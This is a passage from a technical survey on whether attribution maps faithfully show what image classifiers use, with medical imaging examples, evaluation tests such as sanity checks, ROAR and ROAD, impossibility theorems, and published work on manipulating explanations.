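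Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices. According to the law firm Cobalt, the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. They mainly concern telling people when they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content, so they do not require a hospital's software to justify a diagnosis.

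The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. Some other software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt, but explaining its outputs does not exempt image analysis software. In 2021 and 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published two sets of non-binding principles that encourage developers to report a system's intended use, its performance for different groups of patients, its limitations and the data used to develop it. The 2024 principles also call for information about how the model works, where appropriate.

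## Do attribution maps show what an image model used?

Nobody has a correct attribution map to compare others with, because drawing one would require knowing how the network reached its score. Radiologists can outline a tumour, but Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) that the model's evidence may lie outside the outline. If a network recognises a tumour by the distorted tissue around it, a faithful map will highlight that tissue instead of the area inside the outline.

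The pointing game is a simple test that compares attribution maps with annotators' outlines of objects. It counts a hit when the brightest point of the map falls on the annotated object. A high hit rate means that the maps agree with the annotators, so it measures plausibility unless someone has separately checked that the model relies on the object.

Inspecting an attribution map by eye can't show whether the model used the highlighted region. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly labels a photograph of a bird. If the map highlights the background, either the model relied on the background or the explanation method failed.

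Researchers have therefore invented many indirect tests. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications on measuring explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups, but found no standard procedure and no consensus on which measures to use. Reviewers also disagree on what makes an explanation good. Dembinsky and colleagues list seven desirable properties, while a well-known earlier scheme lists twelve.

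### Scrambling the weights

When nobody knows what a model used, one way to test a map is to change the model and see whether the map changes too. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when they are replaced with random numbers cannot explain what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights layer by layer, from the output back towards the pixels, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

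The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient and discards the negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, which makes its maps crisp and attractive. The maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

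The Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several of the network's layers had been scrambled, but its positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by that pixel's change from the baseline, so the image remains visible whatever the gradients are. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken a map of a scrambled network for a real explanation.

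The result can also depend on the similarity measure. When measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM's maps of a photograph classifier stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did. This fits what Paissan and colleagues found with sounds.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that SSIM also rewards noise. One of its factors is

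(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two identical maps have a covariance of 1, so the factor is 1. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about 0, so the factor is about 0.005. A low similarity counts as a good result, so a method that drew random dots would get an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

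Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after layers are scrambled. When they scrambled only the later layers of VGG-16, the intact early layers still responded weakly to plain surfaces such as grass and a lake's surface. The scrambled layers therefore had little information about those areas, which stayed unimportant. ResNet-34, another standard network, has connections that carry signals past each layer unchanged, so scrambling one layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original ones. A map that changed completely would have been misleading.

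They then blurred image regions in the order each method ranked them. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, which is almost the opposite of the scrambling test's result.

The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the check because its maps picked out the relevant object for the trained network but not for a random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results depend on how the random weights are drawn.

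These points do not fully defend Guided Backpropagation. Its maps of ordinary photographs barely changed even when every layer was randomized, and the argument about intact early layers does not apply in that case. But a photograph with one prominent object is a poor test, because a map of its edges may look like a map of the evidence the model used.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal tests change the image without changing the model. The deletion and insertion tests that Ranjan and colleagues ran on speech have a direct equivalent for images. In deletion, a tester blanks the highest-ranked pixels first. In insertion, the tester starts with a blank image and restores those pixels first. If the map is faithful, the model's score should drop quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

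Suppose a photograph of a dog has four equal parts: head, body, grass and sky. Map A ranks them in that order and map B in reverse. The table gives the model's probability for "dog" as a tester blanks out more of the image.

| Share blanked | Following map A | Following map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

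Testers usually summarise each curve by the area under it. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.23 for map A and 0.68 for map B, so map A does better on the deletion test. In the insertion test, where a larger area is better, map A scores 0.68 and map B 0.23.

However, blanked images look like nothing the model has seen, so its score may fall because the image is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ordinary photographs with a constant colour, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, but the original network had never learned to classify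 images altered this way.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain.

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop gives the explanation method a better score.

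The full study involved training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. For some popular methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, removing the chosen pixels lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels did, and often less. An edge detector did as well as these methods or better. SmoothGrad was also no better than random, but a version that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better than all of these.

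Retraining has the same drawback here as in Buck and colleagues' test on machine sounds, because the new network can learn to use evidence that the original one ignored. A map that correctly highlighted a metal letter could therefore get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, and that accuracy may not drop until every copy of repeated information is gone. They argue that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original model.

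*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) weakened that argument with an experiment on bird photographs. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28% when one randomly placed rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither method used any information about a model. The rectangle often covered a whole beak or wing, while the scattered gaps left enough of the surroundings to fill in the missing detail.

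The researchers then blurred the attribution maps. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it cannot add information about the model. It still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, though many of the improvements were small. Some of the improvements may reflect more accurate maps, because blurring can average out errors in a speckled map. But a method that produces smooth blobs has an advantage in this test that does not come from capturing more information about the model.

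### Filling the gaps

The shape of the blanked regions can also reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map leads the tester to blank the object, but a retrained network can still infer the side from the position of the blank. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map fails the test.

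The same thing happens with ordinary categories. A network trained only on the pattern of removed pixels, without any of the image's colours, had to choose between ten kinds of object and animal. With one method's maps, it was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the gaps hard to see. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

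x = (1/6) × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours are 100, 100, 120 and 120 and the diagonal ones are 90, 110, 110 and 130, the direct neighbours contribute 73.3 and the diagonal ones 36.7, so the pixel becomes 110. When several adjacent pixels are missing, the software solves for all their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

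The way the gaps were filled had a large effect on the rankings. Testers can remove the highest-ranked pixels first, which should lower accuracy quickly if the map is good, or the lowest-ranked first, which should lower it slowly. When the gaps were filled with a constant colour, these two versions of the test ranked eight methods in unrelated orders (a rank correlation of −0.01). One form of SmoothGrad came last among four related methods in one version and first in the other. With ROAD's filling, the correlation rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without it. Retraining changed the rankings so little that Rong and colleagues dropped it, which cut the time for testing one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

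ROAD still has the weakness for smooth maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, raise a different objection, which is that neighbouring pixels may restore some of the evidence that the test was supposed to remove. Their method, Adversarial Information Masking (AIM), takes replacement pixels from an adversarial copy of the image. Software makes this copy by changing every pixel slightly, in whatever direction makes the model more likely to be wrong. If M is 1 for the pixels to replace and 0 for the rest, the altered image is

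x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ x_adv

AIM replaces the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest in one copy of an image and those it ranks lowest in another, then compares the model's accuracy on the two copies. For a random map, the difference should average 0, so random maps can be used to check the test itself. Hsieh and colleagues report that AIM generally came closer to 0 on this check than blanking the pixels or filling them in from their neighbours.

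They also checked how well the two removal orders agreed. AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of input, but most of those involved sound or recordings of brain activity. In the nine image combinations, AIM led in five and filling from neighbours led in four. The choice of replacement also affected which method won on images. A smoothed relative of Grad-CAM won with AIM, while Grad-CAM itself won with both alternatives.

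AIM's images stay close to the originals, but the test assumes that the areas where an adversarial change easily misleads a model are also the areas the model uses in an ordinary image, which may not be true.

### Birds with removable parts

Removal would be a cleaner test if the model had already learned to handle images with missing parts. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides such training with computer-drawn birds of 50 species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and software can redraw any bird without one of these parts. The 50,000 training images include incomplete birds, so a bird without a beak is familiar to the network. When the visible parts fit several species, the training treats all of them as equally correct, which avoids labelling incomplete birds wrongly.

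The main test of faithfulness removes one part at a time and records how far the logit drops. It then adds up the map's scores within each part and checks whether the parts with larger drops also have higher totals. The test also applies to other kinds of explanation, such as prototypes, if there is a sensible way to convert them into one importance score per part.

The drops in the logit still only estimate how much each part matters to the network. Suppose a species has both a unique beak and a unique tail, and the network can identify it from either one. Removing just one changes nothing, so both get an importance of 0, although removing both would change the answer. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately. Another of their tests handles this example better. They designed the species, so they know which sets of parts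 are enough to identify each one, and they give a map full marks if it highlights all the parts in any such set.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, use real photographs, for which the right answer is known less precisely. They arrange the photographs in grids like those Böhle and colleagues used to test B-cos maps. Two of the four photographs in each grid belong to the target class, and the score is the share of positive attribution that falls on them. If the target class is "cat" and the two cat photographs receive 8 of the 10 units of positive attribution, the score is 0.8. The test assumes that evidence for "cat" appears mainly in the cat photographs, and it cannot show whether a map highlights the right part of a cat.

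They also propose using an idea from psychology to test the measures. If a measure ranks explanation methods differently from one image to the next, it is a poor basis for choosing a method. A measure that ranks them consistently can still be wrong.

### Rankings change with the network

A result from computer-drawn birds would be more useful if methods performed similarly across images and networks. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 methods on ordinary photographs and ten collections of medical images. They used the methods to explain three networks: ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-Base, a vision transformer; and the image half of CLIP, a transformer trained on images paired with text. They ranked the methods on six measures, including deletion, insertion and how much a map changes when the image changes slightly.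 The table gives the average rank of three methods on photographs and on CT scans, where 1 is best.

| Network | Images | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 2.67 | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| ResNet-50 | CT | 7.78 | 5.78 | 6.67 |
| ViT-Base | Photographs | 2.17 | 4.50 | 6.17 |
| ViT-Base | CT | 4.00 | 7.33 | 6.67 |
| CLIP | Photographs | 6.17 | 2.83 | 5.33 |
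| CLIP | CT | 4.22 | 7.56 | 4.44 |

Across all the datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. On ViT-Base, SmoothGrad beat only one method, a version of Integrated Gradients that follows random paths and served as a lower bound. Architecture cannot fully explain these differences, because CLIP and ViT-Base have the same basic design and differ mainly in their training.

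An average over six measures is a rough summary, since some of them have little to do with faithfulness. For example, a method that always drew the same map would be perfectly stable. Even the faithfulness measures disagreed. On photographs, Grad-CAM's maps of ViT-Base had the best insertion score, but their deletion score was about twice that of a variant of Integrated Gradients (lower is better). Kowsar and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse maps cover the object, which restores the model's score quickly, but also cover a lot that the model does not need. Doctors most need a reliable map when a model is wrong, but the benchmark does not show how maps behave then because it included only images that the models had classified correctly.

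*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict in models that label every pixel of an image. A method that masks regions one at a time did best on a deletion test, but a gradient method gave the most stable maps. The masking method had an advantage because it resembles the deletion test, as occlusion did in the test on machine sounds.

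### Breast MRI and the choice of mask

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four versions of the deletion test on a single model. The model, built on a vision transformer, classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. Using 116 scans, they replaced the removed patches with extreme black in one version, extreme white in another and the darkest value in the scan in a third. The fourth version used attention masking, which makes the transformer compute its answer as though the patches did not exist. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for a random order and three of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout adapts attention rollout, using gradients to explain a particular class, and HiResCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM.

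| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method clearly beat a random order, so a hospital that ran only this version might have concluded that every map was worthless. With attention masking, all three methods in the table clearly beat a random order. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the soundest version because it leaves the rest of the scan unchanged and adds no strange patches.

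They conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, but their results support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places with all four replacements, and their scores were too close to rank one above the other. The choice of replacement had a much larger effect on whether the maps did better than chance.

They also found that many comparisons are unfair in a way that is easy to miss. Grad-CAM explains one class, whereas plain attention rollout gives the same map for every class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to remove this advantage, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind attention rollout's 0.413, so part of its lead had come from explaining a specific class. The model classified only 57% of the scans correctly, and the rankings may differ for a more accurate model.

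### Mammograms of dense breasts

Dense breast tissue and many cancers both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide the cancers. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested whether attribution maps are also worse at locating cancers in dense breasts, using 1,345 views of breasts with cancer and three kinds of convolutional network. In the pointing game, the peak of the Grad-CAM map landed within 5 millimetres of the cancer in 58% of non-dense breasts and 44% of dense ones.

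The audit is valuable mainly because it separates several possible causes of this gap. One is a difference in how easily the cancers can be hit by chance. If the area around a cancer covers 5% of the breast, a random point hits it 5% of the time, so large cancers are easier to hit. Random points would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance did not cause the gap.

The audit also scored maps by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of attribution per pixel inside the cancer to attribution per pixel in the rest of the breast. A uniform map scores 0 for a cancer of any size, and each additional point (one bit) means the ratio doubles. If a cancer covers 2% of the breast and receives 4% of the attribution, the score is about 1.

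Differences between the patients explained much of the gap. Cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located poorly regardless of breast density. The table shows the difference in map quality between dense and non-dense breasts, before and after adjusting for the type of cancer, its size and similar factors. Negative numbers mean the maps were worse in dense breasts.

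| Method | Hits per 100 cancers, before | Hits per 100 cancers, after | Ratio score, before | Ratio score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

After correction for multiple tests, only occlusion's ratio score still showed a significant gap. Most of that gap came from one of the three networks, and it was no longer significant when the analysis let these factors affect each method differently. Density might influence which types of cancer radiologists find, in which case the adjustment removes part of a real effect.

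The image itself could also be responsible. To check, Jaheen scored a simple filter that uses no classifier and marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings. The filter scored 0.44 bits worse in dense breasts, so cancers there are harder to see, but the three methods had larger gaps. Grad-CAM's gap disappeared when the networks' weights were replaced with random numbers, so that gap depended on something the networks had learned.

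As a final control, software filled in each cancer from the surrounding tissue and measured how much more the malignancy score fell than when patches of the same shape were filled in elsewhere. The extra fall was smaller in dense breasts, so the networks relied less on the cancer in those images. A faithful map should then highlight the cancer less, so some of the maps that missed it may have accurately shown what the networks used.

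The maps also passed a version of ROAD, since removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the score more than removing the lowest-ranked ones in 94% to 99% of views. But Grad-CAM's peaks missed the cancer in about half of the views. A hospital that used only ROAD would have approved maps that it might have rejected if it had used only the pointing game. With either test alone, it would not have learned that the classifiers were relying less on some cancers.

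### What a passed test supports

Suppose a hospital wants to display Grad-CAM maps next to its pneumonia scores, and a supplier reports that the method passed a weight-scrambling test. The hospital can conclude that the maps in that test depended on the network's weights. However, maps full of noise could also pass, and Grad-CAM may not pass the same test on the hospital's own network.

A deletion test on that network and its own X-rays would be better evidence. If Grad-CAM beats a random order and an edge detector, with more than one way of filling in the deleted pixels, the highlighted pixels probably do affect the score more than others. But this result is an average, so some of the maps could still be wrong, and the test would not show which ones. The test also uses only the ranking of the pixels, so it cannot show that a region with twice the attribution had twice the effect.

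A doctor looking at one patient's map may want to know whether that patient's score depended on the bright patch in the lower left lung. The method's good record on other X-rays can't show whether it did. Someone would have to edit that patch and run the model again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers.

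## What attribution methods cannot establish

A better map of the kind that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and related methods produce would not remove the need to edit a patch and run the model again. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that scores from these methods can be no better than guessing for some questions about how a model behaves near a particular input. *PNAS* published the proof in 2024.

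### Two models with the same score

The problem already arises with one input. Let x be the brightness of a single patch of an X-ray, and suppose that two models compute these pneumonia logits from it:

f(x) = x
g(x) = 4x − 3x²

The patch has x = 1 in the patient's image and x = 0 in the baseline, where it is black. Both models' logits rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 for the patient's image. SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide that increase among the inputs, and only the patch can receive it, so the patch scores 1 in both models.

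The positive score does not establish that a slightly brighter patch would raise the logit, though a doctor might read it that way. Brightening the patch from x = 1 to x = 1.1 raises f to 1.1 but lowers g to 0.77. The slope of f is 1 everywhere, while g peaks at x = 0.67 and has a slope of 4 − 6 = −2 at x = 1.

Anyone who sees only the score has to use the same rule for both models. If they answer "brighter means higher" 70% of the time, they will be right about f 70% of the time and about g 30% of the time. Any other rule, including tossing a coin, also gives two rates that add up to 100%. A score of 0 does not mean the slope is 0 either, since 4x − 4x² scores 0 at x = 1, where its slope is −4.

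These scores correctly measure how much the logit differs between a black patch and the real patch, but the doctor wanted to know what a small change to the real patch would do.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the output from the baseline (or from the average output, if there are many baselines). It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

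The set of possible models also has to be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour farther away, and the question has to concern a neighbourhood of the input that does not include the whole baseline. Neural networks easily meet the first condition.

The proof relies on changing the model at the baseline while leaving it unchanged near the input. Completeness ties the score to the output at the baseline, so this changes the score. For example, g gets a score of 5 if it stays the same around x = 1 but is changed to equal −4 at x = 0. Any local behaviour is therefore compatible with any score, and linearity allows the same construction for each of many inputs.

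The theorem applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients because both methods satisfy completeness and linearity. Researchers sometimes misreport it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for example, describes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient, −2 in the case of g, correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change but can be badly wrong for larger ones. It predicts that darkening the patch from 1 to 0 would raise the logit by 2, but the logit actually falls by 1. Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE do not guarantee completeness either, but their exclusion from the theorem is not evidence that they predict such effects well. Bilodeau and colleagues left open whether the theorem covers conditional SHAP, which replaces hidden features with values that are likely given the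 visible ones.

This is a worst-case result. The proof shows that any score could come from a badly behaved model, not that trained networks usually behave like g. Experiments are needed to determine how often a score would mislead a doctor about a real chest X-ray network.

### What a user would need to know about the model

If the doctor knew that the model was a straight line, the score of 1 would reveal the slope. So how informative the score is depends on what the user already knows. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on this observation. In the theory, the user starts with every model they consider possible, keeps those that match the prediction, and then keeps only those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs.

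A model's gradient at one input helps predict its output at nearby inputs only if the user also knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Suppose a user knows that a model outputs 1 at x = 1, with a slope of −2. If the slope can change arbitrarily fast, it may reverse immediately, so the user can infer nothing about the output at 1.1. If the user also knows that the slope changes by at most 6 per unit of x, the output at 1.1 must lie within ½ × 6 × 0.1² = 0.03 of the linear estimate, 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

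Günther and colleagues prove the general version. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions, even when their slope is limited, but become informative when the rate at which the slope changes is also limited. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees (models that apply a series of yes-or-no tests) of unlimited depth, but informative for trees of limited depth. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently flexible model can match each one by changing only in a tiny region.

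This result covers more methods than the earlier theorem, since it includes the gradient, but it sets a demanding standard, under which an explanation counts only if it rules something out with certainty. An engineer looking for a bug needs only a good hint, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for that. Their proofs also concern tabular data, and they leave images to later work.

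Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, approach the matter from the other side and ask how far a score can stray from the gradient. Under completeness, linearity and some further conditions, the scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is 0 for f. For g it is 3, the gap between −2 and the actual score of 1. Their upper limit on the remainder is

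(L × d / 2) × M

where M is the model's greatest curvature, d is the number of inputs and L measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the model. So scores are safe to read as slopes when the model is nearly straight. For an image with 50,000 pixels, however, d / 2 is 25,000, and the limit promises little unless the curvature is minute.

### Changing the map without changing the prediction

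Someone can also tamper with an attribution map without changing the model's prediction. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for tiny pixel changes that would alter the map as much as possible but keep the predicted label the same. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, but the maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT shifted to areas that nobody would consider important.

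Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. Their software adjusts the altered image x′ to minimise

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖²

Here h is the attribution map, F is the network's output and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. The attack gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and gave another image a map that spelled out a message that the explanation was manipulated. It worked on six methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, with 100 images for each, and no classification changed. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that the maps of CLIP, a newer model, can also be manipulated toward a chosen target without changing its predictions.

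The cause is that a network's gradient can change sharply where its output hardly changes at all. A network with two pixels, a and b, is enough to show it:

output = a + ReLU(b − a)

A simple model might output the larger of two pixel values, a and b. With pixels (0.500, 0.501), the output is 0.501 and the gradient is (0, 1), so b gets all the credit. With pixels (0.501, 0.500), the output is still 0.501, but the gradient is (1, 0). A change of 0.001 in each pixel has moved all the credit from b to a.

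On a graph with axes a and b, images with the same output form a line, and the gradient is always perpendicular to that line. Here the line has a corner where a equals b, and the gradient changes direction as the image passes the corner. A deep ReLU network has a vast number of such corners, so a tiny step in a well-chosen direction can cross many of them.

The manipulated maps correctly show the gradient of the altered image, and Ghorbani and colleagues regard the network as fragile rather than the methods as broken. But a doctor reads a map as showing what is visible in the scan, and two scans that no one can tell apart may have quite different maps.

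### Smoothing the corners

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed rounding off the corners. When computing the map, but not the prediction, the software replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus with a large β is almost the same function as ReLU, and a smaller β gives it a gentler bend. "Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" proves that, in a network with softplus units, moving between two images with the same output can change the direction of the gradient by at most β × C × the distance travelled, where C depends on the network's weights. In the paper's experiments, a β of about 1 worked well and largely restored the original maps. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, compared with one for softplus.

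In the two-pixel network, smoothing with β = 1 gives these results:

| Pixels (a, b) | Output | Gradient | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.500, 0.501) | 0.501 | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.501, 0.500) | 0.501 | (1, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.200, 0.900) | 0.900 | (0, 1) | (0.33, 0.67) |

The first two rows now agree, and sharing the credit seems reasonable when the pixels are almost tied. But in the last row, pixel a gets a third of the credit even though it has no effect on the output unless it rises by 0.7. This happens because the smoothed map describes a smoother network than the one that made the prediction. Smoothing is also an incomplete defence, because an attacker who knows about it can attack the smoothed map directly, though this is harder.

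Developers can instead train the network to have less curvature. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines softplus units with penalties on large weights and on curvature, and the resulting maps were clearly steadier when random noise was added to the image. Computing the curvature exactly is very slow, so *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains networks to have wider gaps between feature scores, which makes the order of the features harder to change. Both methods require retraining the model, although the main attraction of attribution maps was that they could explain a working model without changing it.

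Some attribution methods also resist tampering better than others, but a map that resists tampering can still be unfaithful to the model. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) tested attacks on 100 pairs of photographs, and the maps from a new method called SRD stayed closer to the originals than those from the gradient, Integrated Gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation.

### Models trained to show misleading maps

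A supplier can hide what a model relies on by retraining the model, without altering the images. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo and colleagues (2019) retrained networks to make their attribution maps highlight the wrong places. In one experiment, they manipulated a network's Grad-CAM maps while also training it to resist adversarial images, and its accuracy held steady throughout.

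Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why there is so much room for this. Real images are a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels. Suppose that two pixels, a and b, are equal in every real image, and compare these two models:

output = a
output = a + 10(a − b)

The two models agree on every real image, so no accuracy test on such images can tell them apart, yet their gradients are (1, 0) and (11, −10). A developer can build a model with gradient (1 + k, −k) for any number k, and each k gives a different map without changing the output on real images. In general, a model's behaviour on real images fixes its gradient only in the directions in which those images vary, and the developer can choose the gradient in the other directions.

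Methods that hide parts of the input have a similar weakness, because they run the model on unnatural inputs. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) cites earlier work that exploited this to make an unfair model look fair in SHAP explanations. The same trick can work against an auditor's own edits if they look artificial, so it helps to make them realistic and not tell the supplier about them in advance.

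### Narrower questions with reliable answers

Defenders of attribution can accept all of this and reply that nobody needs a score that answers every question. Running the model on a brighter patch shows whether brightening it by 0.1 raises the logit. That one extra run distinguishes f from g, which have the same attribution score of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the task concretely and then querying the model repeatedly. A hospital, for example, would first have to decide which edits matter. If one in ten of those edits would reverse a diagnosis, 29 chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

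A score can also help answer a well-chosen question, but the question depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 instead of 0, the patch scores 0.5 in model f and −0.25 in model g, because g's output falls over most of the range between the baseline and the patch's actual value. A reader who does not know the baseline cannot tell which comparison a score describes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) therefore propose in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that studies report the baseline and the other choices behind their scores, such as how the software fills in hidden features.

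Researchers often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is near 0. Bhattacharjee and colleagues settled the narrow question of whether this is justified. Suppose a model's inputs record whether an X-ray has a hospital tag and whether it was taken at the bedside, and that half the X-rays in the data have both properties and half have neither.

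| Tag | Bedside | Occurs in the data | Output | SHAP score for the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | 0.5 |

The tag scores 0 on every X-ray in the data, yet removing it from a bedside X-ray changes the output from 1 to 2. In this small example, the bedside column alone would still reproduce the outputs on the real data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a case in which discarding a feature that scores 0 is harmful, because the remaining features cannot reproduce the outputs even on the real data.

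Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores, which creates the missing combinations and raises the tag's average score to 0.25. They proved that discarding a feature is safe if its average score on the shuffled data is small, and the proof also covers KernelSHAP, the approximation most people use. Shuffling suits tables better than images, because shuffling each pixel separately would turn X-rays into something like static.

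Caraker and colleagues show that a single model cannot establish how important each feature is to the task in general. When two features carry nearly the same information, one trained network may rely on the first and another on the second. The researchers give a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and order all the features without ties. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. Averaging the scores of 25 or more models makes the ranking stable but leaves the two features tied. Neighbouring pixels in an X-ray also carry much of the same information, so two networks trained on the same scans may have different maps, each correct for its own network. A map from one network is therefore weak evidence about where the disease shows in the image.

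## Does interpretability cost accuracy?

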